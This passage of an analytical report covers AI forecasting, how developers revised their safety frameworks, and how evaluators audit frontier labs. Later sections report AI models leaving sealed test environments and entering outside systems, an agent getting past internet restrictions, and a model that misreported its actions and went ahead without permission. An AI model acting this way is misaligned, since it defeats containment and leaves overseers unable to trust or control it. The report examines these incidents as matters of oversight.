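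Epoch AI's index allows a fairer test. Its trend, based on models released up to June 2026, predicted about 169 points for early December, with a 90 percent chance that the next record would fall between 165 and 175. Progress was slower than the trend for the first two months, and by mid-August the record, still held by Claude Fable 5, was two points below the line. Progress then sped up, and late in the year Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, put the best model at 174, five points above the line but still inside the range. Globaia's score for GPT-4 is four points lower than Epoch AI's, so the two probably use different editions of the index, and the comparison is not exact.

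Forecasts of general AI are much less reliable. In the large survey of AI researchers described earlier, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that this second date was 2164 in the previous survey, and that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. On the forecasting website Metaculus, estimates for general AI fell from 50 years away to about five.

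Changes in forecasts of general AI could mean that forecasters are learning from new evidence. But no such forecast has yet come true or clearly failed, so there is no track record to show who forecasts well. Forecasters have also answered different questions. A person could expect machines to beat people at every task by 2047 and still think that many employers will take decades to use them.

Detailed models don't avoid this uncertainty. The AI Futures Project dates the Automated Coder partly from the growth of time horizons, and METR points out that changing one number in its model moves the date from 2028 to 2050. The number describes how much longer or shorter each doubling takes than the one before. If the next doubling takes D and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

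D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r).

A time horizon of 16 hours would have to double about seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. If the next doubling takes four months and the rate never changes, all seven will take 28 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, they will take 21 months, and if each takes 10 percent more, 38 months. A few years of noisy measurements are not enough to distinguish these cases. It is also unclear what a time horizon of several years would mean, because projects of that length involve working with other people and METR's tasks don't.

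### Whether automated research is speeding progress

If AI is speeding up AI research, the past rate of progress is a poor guide to the future rate. Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on whether this is happening. Its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines of code rather than their value.

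In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also tests each new model on making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster less than a year later. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

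In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve in about a week of work. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

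Much faster work on one task can have a modest effect on research as a whole. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If writing code was half the work and is now eight times faster, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only go twice as fast. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, and many experiments still have to wait for computing power.

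Choosing what to do next could be the hardest part of research to automate. To test how well models do this, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly.

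The effect on the finished models is harder to see. While Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at the same 14 points a year. A doubling of the pace that lasted all spring should have made the scores rise faster by June, but it had not. However, improvements may be getting harder to find, and automation may have kept the rate from falling. The models released by June also came partly from research done months earlier, with weaker tools.

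The late-2026 score of 174 might be the first sign that the index is rising faster than its trend, but one high reading from a different edition of the index is weak evidence. If the score is comparable with the June record, the index gained more than 11 points in about half a year, compared with the 7 expected from the trend. Amodei also said that progress had become much faster since about the summer. However, the index had already accelerated once, in 2024, for other reasons. Epoch AI links that acceleration to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, at a time when AI wrote little of the code.

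Developers should know about new capabilities sooner than outsiders. But even Anthropic recognised one acceleration in its own work only afterwards, and its November announcement about automated research relied partly on speedups that it expected but had not yet seen.

### How far ahead a date can be trusted

The index can be predicted six months ahead accurately enough to be useful. Epoch AI's range for early December ran from about four points below the trend to six above it, which means progress could be about three months behind the trend or five months ahead. Epoch AI mainly compares its curves on six-month forecasts because there is too little data to test longer ones properly.

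Forecasts of time horizons spread out faster, as the growth implied by three of the published doubling times shows.

| Time ahead | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days | Fastest divided by slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 8 times | 17 times | 4.7 |
| 36 months | 48 times | 512 times | 5,000 times | 105 |

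In a six-month forecast, the choice of doubling time matters about as much as the error in measuring today's models, and in a 12-month forecast it matters more. If Epoch AI's range keeps widening at the same rate, it will run from about 172 to 184 points in June 2027, or from four months behind the trend to more than six months ahead. That assumes the trend stays linear, which is a riskier assumption than it was a year ago because automated research could change the trend. Someone planning 12 months ahead can reasonably say that a given score will probably arrive within a window of about a year. For a specific danger, such as a model that can attack a bank on its own, the window has to be wider, because nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to it.

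A time horizon that starts at 16 hours would reach about 770 hours (less than five months of full-time work) after 36 months at the slowest rate in the table, and 80,000 hours (a 40-year career) at the fastest. Measurements can't narrow this range much, so a date three years away is only useful as one of several scenarios. Even a safeguard that takes 18 months to build needs a longer forecast than anyone has tested.

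## Why some physical systems are easier to forecast

Forecasts of the Earth's average temperature can be accurate decades ahead, but earthquakes and next month's weather are harder to predict than Epoch AI's index is six months ahead. People who doubt AI forecasts often contrast them with forecasts of physical systems, but that contrast holds only for the more predictable physical systems.

### Climate projections that came true

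Climate scientists have published projections of global warming since 1970, so the early ones can now be checked. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 of them with the temperatures that followed. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four overestimated the warming, and three underestimated it.

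A projection can fail because the model is wrong about how temperature responds to greenhouse gases, or because the scientists assumed the wrong emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming in each projection with its forcing, which is the change that greenhouse gases and other human influences make to the Earth's energy balance. They scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

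implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues. The scenario they thought most plausible had about 54 percent more warming than the world experienced. But its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the real one, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, such as CFCs. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol after Hansen published, which a climate model could not have predicted. Correcting for the faster forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves the projection about 20 percent too warm, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

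Some of the successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them warm too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, because the correction raised some projections' scores and lowered others.

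Still, 0.69 is impressive for projections made decades ahead. The laws that govern how gases trap heat don't change, and a degree means the same today as it did in 1970. Warming also rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, according to the IPCC's sixth assessment.

Even this relation is uncertain. The IPCC's likely range for warming from the same 1,000 billion tonnes is 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The IPCC also can't rule out abrupt changes, such as much faster melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, and it has low confidence in projections of hail and severe storms in most regions.

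### A system's response and the choices behind it

Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to predict emissions accurately, because emissions depend on behaviour, technology, and economic and population growth. Most of the old projections overestimated carbon dioxide, and some had it rising up to twice as fast as it did. Modellers therefore usually describe several possible futures and work out the warming in each.

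Engineers can calculate how much electricity a solar panel will produce in a given place, but the number of panels installed is harder to forecast because it depends on subsidies, factories and prices. Official forecasts of solar deployment, including those of the International Energy Agency, were repeatedly too low in the 2000s and 2010s. The agency presents its scenarios as the results of stated policies rather than as predictions. But governments kept adding policies and manufacturers kept cutting prices, so anyone who planned around those scenarios would have expected far too little solar power.

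A forecaster needs to know both how a system responds and what people will choose to do to it. Earthquakes are hard to predict even though people's choices cause very few of them. According to the USGS, the US government's geological agency, no scientist has ever predicted the date, place and magnitude of a major earthquake. Scientists can only calculate the probability of one in a given area over a number of years. That is enough for a city to require strong buildings, because the rule doesn't depend on the date. Similarly, an AI developer can require strong security once it has a model worth stealing, without predicting when someone will try to steal the weights.

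In 1966, scientists using an early model of the atmosphere found that errors in weather forecasts doubled about every five days, which led to the usual estimate that forecasts can be useful for at most two weeks. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks, and halving the initial error extends a useful forecast by only five days. The Earth's average temperature is easier to predict because most of the variation in the weather cancels out over the whole planet and several decades.

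*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit on weather forecasting. Vonich and Hakim took 732 forecasts for 2020 by GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions to bring each forecast as close as possible to the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, some skill lasted 33 days. But they needed to know the later weather to make the adjustments, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in real time.

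The adjustments may also have made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 percent. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and its forecasts improved by a similar amount. They therefore couldn't determine from the improvement alone whether the starting conditions or the model had been wrong. To help separate the two, they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts.

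AI planners face a similar problem. If models reach a 160-hour time horizon six months early, the planner may have started from too low a measurement or assumed too long a doubling time. In the first case, every later date should move up by six months. In the second, more distant dates should move up more. Comparing the trend with an independent measure, such as a capability index, can help the planner decide which correction to make.

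### Technological progress as a random walk

Technology is harder to forecast than the climate but easier than government policy. People choose what to work on, but many of these choices together can produce a steady trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors and beer, and studied the 53 whose costs were clearly falling.

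They describe progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then each year

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock whose effect is permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels 20 percent more expensive this year, the model predicts that they will stay 20 percent more expensive than they would otherwise have been, even as costs resume their fall.

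To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond extend the average drift of the past m years. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term inside the brackets comes from shocks that build up over the forecast period. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from a limited record, and it matters more in longer forecasts. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about K.

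For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Over ten years, the formula gives

(32/30) × (10 + 100/33) = 13.9.

The square root is 3.7, and multiplying it by K gives a typical error of 0.56 in the logarithm of cost, or a factor of 1.75. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the central forecast for 2023 was $0.30, with a typical range of $0.17 to $0.53. Dividing the error of 0.56 by the yearly drift gives 5.6 years of progress, so a ten-year forecast of when modules will reach a given price could easily be off by five years.

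| Forecast period | Central forecast per watt | Typical range | Typical error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.74 | $0.63 to $0.87 | 1.6 |
| 5 years | $0.50 | $0.34 to $0.72 | 3.7 |
| 10 years | $0.30 | $0.17 to $0.53 | 5.6 |
| 20 years | $0.11 | $0.05 to $0.27 | 8.8 |

The real errors are larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs. With Farmer and Lafond's correction for this, the ten-year error rises to about 7.5 years. Farmer and Lafond tested the corrected method by making more than 6,000 forecasts as if from various past dates, and the errors grew with the forecast period much as the model predicted.

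Longer records also gave better forecasts. If AI behaved like the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, a planner would do better to use METR's doubling time since 2019, which is 196 days, than its doubling time since 2024, which is 89 days. Some of those technologies also had breaks in their trends, but not enough to spoil the forecasts. AI probably did speed up in 2024, so the recent rate deserves more weight, but a planner should keep the slower one as a scenario.

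Farmer and Lafond forecast from time alone. Another method, Wright's law, predicts costs from the total amount manufacturers have produced, on the theory that they learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than forecasting from time alone. Production may still matter, because the two methods make nearly the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate and differ only when its growth changes. In AI, they would differ if developers halved their spending on compute. A planner who expects pacing should therefore forecast from compute as well as time.

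### Where AI resembles a physical system

AI has one relation that looks rather like a physical law. Developers track a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity and measures how badly it predicts text. As the training compute C grows, the loss L falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, often written as

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b).

L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. Researchers estimate L₀, a and b from smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, using ten times as much compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above L₀. Sarma and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws among the few real predictive signals in AI forecasting. A developer can estimate a model's loss before paying to train it, which is an advantage of OpenAI's proposal to base thresholds on perplexity.

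However, a planner needs to know what the model can do, and its abilities follow the curve less closely. Suppose a cyberattack has 100 steps and the model has to get every one right.

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent |

A smooth improvement on each step produces a sudden jump in success at the whole attack. The jump would be less sharp in practice because a model can often retry a step. But an evaluator who tests only complete attacks may see no progress until the model is dangerous, so it is better to test the steps separately as well.

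Models also improve unevenly across tasks, and Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image. A developer can use the expected loss to decide when to run its most thorough tests, but not to predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

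Some average measures of AI progress have followed regular trends for years, which is the best argument against the view that AI is unpredictable. Epoch AI's index, for example, stayed close to a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, even as developers changed their methods.

This is better than the record of other technologies would suggest. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, whose size, K, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows at a rate of 2.08 a year, more than twice the rate for DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in their data. Their relation would give it a K of 1.6. With six yearly changes to learn from, a one-year forecast would typically be wrong by about a year of progress. This comparison is rough because it extends their relation far beyond the data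 behind it and applies it to a time horizon rather than an index.

The index, like the Earth's average temperature, is probably steady because it averages over so much. That makes it good enough for deciding how many evaluators to hire over the next six months, but a dangerous ability, like a storm, is harder to forecast.

### What makes AI harder to date

Emissions come from billions of people, who use cars, boilers and power stations that last for years or decades, so the total rarely changes quickly. By contrast, a handful of companies decide how much compute goes into frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that computing power will remain important. Because data centres take a long time to build, the plans roughly indicate how much compute companies could have in the next year or two.

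Companies' decisions about how to use that compute are harder to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 because of safety concerns, and extrapolating a trend would not have predicted either delay. A planner can account for this by tying a deadline to the company's decisions. For example, a rule could require a safeguard to be ready before the company starts its first training run above 10²⁷ operations. If the company moved the run forward by three months, the deadline would move with it.

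AI also has no unit as stable as a degree. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with ordinary products. A kilowatt-hour of electricity stays the same, but television sets have improved so much that their price alone understates the progress. AI tests become outdated even faster, so a score on one of today's tests will probably mean little as a target for 2029. Developers should instead describe the task, such as breaking into a network with specified defences. Before they retire a test, they should run it and its replacement on the same models.

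AI can also speed up its own development. The climate has feedbacks too. Warming thaws permafrost, for instance, which releases more greenhouse gases, and the IPCC takes this into account in its carbon budgets. The difficulty with AI is that nobody knows how strong the feedback is or how quickly it is growing. Suppose each unit of progress leads to f further units because better models help with research, and each of those leads to f more. If f is below 1, the total is

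1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f).

If researchers estimate f at 0.3, give or take 0.1, the total is between 1.25 and 1.67. At 0.8, with the same margin, the total is between 3.3 and 10. If f reaches 1, progress keeps building on itself until something such as a shortage of computing power slows it. The same measurement error therefore matters much more when AI does most of the research. As automation increases, planners should allow for earlier dates and review their forecasts more often, even if their measurements are as good as before.

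Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but a respected forecast that AI will automate research by 2028 may bring that date forward by persuading investors to fund more data centres and rivals to work faster. A forecast of disaster may instead help prevent the disaster. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet. If this does not happen, he may have been wrong, or developers may have heeded his warning and prevented it.

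OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 is partly a forecast and partly a plan, because the company can assign staff and compute to meet it. Safety planners therefore shouldn't treat it as independent evidence of how hard the research is. Companies also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Farmer and Lafond list vested interest among the reasons expert forecasts can be biased, and note that for several decades forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

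Forecasters can make predictions easier to check by giving two dates, one for development at full speed and one for a specified slowdown. If developers slow down, people can judge the forecast by the second date, much as Hausfather and colleagues judged old climate models after accounting for actual emissions.

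## Whether developers keep to their milestones

Even a developer with a good forecast may abandon a milestone when it becomes hard to keep. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise 29 months later, as its models were approaching the thresholds that would have tested it.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic described its old policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as unconditional, but Williams and Freund point out that a footnote contained an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the clause much broader. If a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds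 without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to regulate.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a new capability level | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | Continue if Anthropic judges that the benefits justify the risk, with delays promised in two cases |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Start from strict safeguards and perhaps relax them | Start from weaker safeguards and strengthen them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
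| States may try to steal model weights | Strong protection required at a higher safety level | Strong protection recommended to the whole industry |
| Models can automate AI research | Explain how safeguards have made the risks acceptable | Carry out the roadmap's projects, and recommend a strong safety argument to the whole industry |

Under another clause of the new policy, if a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. When Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. In April the company added that it might also pause in situations the policy doesn't list, though pausing is no longer the default.

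Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace, but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under a promise to pause, deploying such a model would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, while pausing would have sent governments a credible warning. If Anthropic instead finds the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and defends deploying anyway, the effect won't be the same. They also argue that if only regulation can solve Anthropic's problem, the company should have pushed harder for it. They were less alarmed than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

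Within nine months of the change, in November, Anthropic met its automated-research threshold with safeguards still unfinished. Under the old policy, it would probably have had to pause or use the escape clause. Instead, it delayed its next training run for a period it set itself, which may have achieved some of what a pause would have.

### How far other rules have loosened

Anthropic had already loosened parts of its policy in October 2024. Under the revised policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would prompt more tests and faster preparation, instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise number.

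In May 2025, eight days before it first activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic decided that those protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of users with a jailbreak, and very little from the few employees capable of stealing a model. The argument is reasonable, but because Anthropic changed the standard about a week before it had to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

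The latest change, in July 2026, narrowed the threshold for automated research. A model no longer crosses it if AI tools greatly speed up research while overall progress stays constant or slows. Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met even this narrower definition.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its rules in April 2025. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The change is smaller than it looks because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. The clause about rivals did loosen the rules, though OpenAI has to meet conditions before using it. OpenAI also stopped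 tracking persuasion in its framework and now deals with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

The claim that most leading developers have loosened their thresholds goes further than the evidence supports. It is well supported for Anthropic and OpenAI, although both kept most of their capability levels and mostly loosened the required safeguards and the consequences of missing them. Google's framework has a similar clause that lets it accept weaker security if it matches its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that some other revisions have weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders can't easily distinguish a retreat from a sensible correction. Developers have also added rules, such as the threshold Anthropic introduced in 2025 for models that could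 help moderately resourced states develop weapons.

### What the frameworks promise

A developer can also avoid breaking promises by making very few. In the same paper, published in December 2025, researchers at SaferAI rated twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, which rewrote its framework in 2026, after the rating.

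The table shows the median company's score in each area, and the score of an imaginary company that matched the best developer on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Reducing risks | 21 percent | 54 percent |
| Governance | 20 percent | 75 percent |

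Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. All of them scored below 25 percent on risk tolerance, or stating the maximum probability and severity of harm they will accept. Without a stated maximum, a developer can call whatever risk remains after its safeguards "acceptable", and nobody can prove otherwise. Companies also had few concrete safeguards against losing control of a model, and mostly described research they hoped to do. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These governance gaps would be among the easiest to close, since other industries have had risk executives and internal audits for decades.

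The researchers rated what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scores involve judgement. Still, the ratings help explain why it's hard to say whether developers keep their commitments, because many frameworks say that a developer "may consider" pausing or will act "as appropriate", and commitments worded that way can't be broken.

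### What made developers stop in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, so they are sometimes willing to accept the setback. But a stop caused by an incident is weak evidence that milestones work.

| Stop | Main cause | Role of a milestone set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops Astra work that lacks the new security, August | Tests could not rule out the Critical level, soon after the attack on Hugging Face | Large, but shared with the incident |
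| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August | An unreleased model reached outside systems | Partial |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and some training environments, summer | Claude models entered other organisations' systems | None apparent |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | An agent got past internet restrictions | None apparent |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model deceived users and exceeded its authority in tests | No capability threshold involved |

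In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) links the pause to the model that had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI was also dealing with the Critical threshold at the time, which may have made the pause longer or stricter. The run restarted on August 28.

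Anthropic had a similar failure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then got into outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

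In September, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of them, for other reasons. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

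The shelved release is the best evidence that testing can stop a model before it does harm. But OpenAI had not published a pass mark for either kind of behaviour, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. OpenAI also lost fairly little by shelving the release, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base.

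Incidents caused most of these stops, probably because frameworks tie safeguards to models' capabilities, while the problems in 2026 came from models' actions and weak containment. A developer could write milestones for incidents too. For example, if an agent reaches an unauthorised system, similar training could stop until outside testers try and fail to repeat the escape. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases include stronger responses to more severe incidents. Zvi wants them to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up, which would warn developers before any damage occurs.

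None of these stops tested whether a developer would wait for six months while a rival released better models. They mostly lasted weeks.

### What happened to corporate climate targets

Companies have been setting voluntary climate targets for much longer than AI developers have been setting capability-tied milestones, and many of the climate deadlines have passed. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, 320 stopped mentioning them, and the remaining 633 met them. The companies that missed their targets saw no significant reaction in their share prices, media coverage or environmental ratings, even though announcing the targets had earned them better coverage and ratings.

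Of the companies that reported a result, 88 percent met their targets. The share falls to 61 percent when the 320 companies that reported no result are included. Some of the companies that succeeded probably benefited from the pandemic, which cut emissions in 2020.

Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* reports that 83 percent of the companies with emissions targets in a Harvard database revised at least one before its deadline. About 42 percent of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 15 percent made it more ambitious, and the rest left its level unchanged.

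Cost seems to be a common reason for weakening climate targets. In a poll for The Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets* (2026), 55 percent of executives named cost, competing uses for capital or the return on investment as the main reason their company might delay or adjust a target. Among S&P 500 companies with targets for emissions from their own operations, 58 percent had not meaningfully cut those emissions since 2021.

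The effect of targets is also unclear. Klement's *About those net zero targets* describes a study by Dietz and Hastreiter of about 2,000 large companies. Three years after adopting a net-zero target, companies had cut their emissions by about 15 percent on average, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Anthropic keeps a public archive of its former goals, including its retired alignment goal, which prevents them from disappearing unnoticed as many climate targets did. Frontier developers also get far more attention than a typical company with an emissions target. But safety is harder to measure than emissions, and companies faced almost no consequences for missing even their emissions deadlines. A published AI milestone therefore probably needs someone whose job is to check it.

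### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could check whether developers keep to their milestones, because they work inside a developer and can see evidence that it doesn't publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised them employee-like access in September, but have granted different amounts of it. The table compares their most detailed arrangements, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi describe.

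| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and limits on which staff the team can talk to |
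| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a broken promise to Apollo would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

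OpenAI's other assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't tell the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In thezvi's view, the most important omission is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may discover dangerous behaviour, but they haven't been asked to check whether the company kept its milestones.

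Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired believe these terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. OpenAI reportedly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, thezvi thinks they may discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

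The terms are still better than those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Time has been another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident.

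Longer visits have produced useful results. METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. But METR's reviews can arrive late. It published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report on November 5, more than two months after the report and five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

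Payment can also give evaluators a conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR doesn't depend on a contract like Accenture's, but Anthropic still chose METR. Outside financial auditors have the same conflict. A simple way to reduce it would be for a regulator to choose the evaluators and charge the developers for the work.

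### Penalties and common standards

An evaluator can expose a broken promise, but a developer may accept the embarrassment if keeping the promise would cost more. Suppose a company cares only about money. It will keep a milestone when

K < q × (F + R),

where K is the cost of waiting, q is the chance that someone discovers the breach, F is the fine, and R is what the company would lose in other ways, such as customers leaving.

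Suppose waiting costs $100 million and R is zero. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not change the developer's decision even if discovery were certain. The $1.2 billion maximum for the European developer in the earlier example would change it if the chance of discovery were above about 8 percent. Evaluators raise the chance of discovery (q) and legislators raise the fine (F), so the two remedies work better together than alone.

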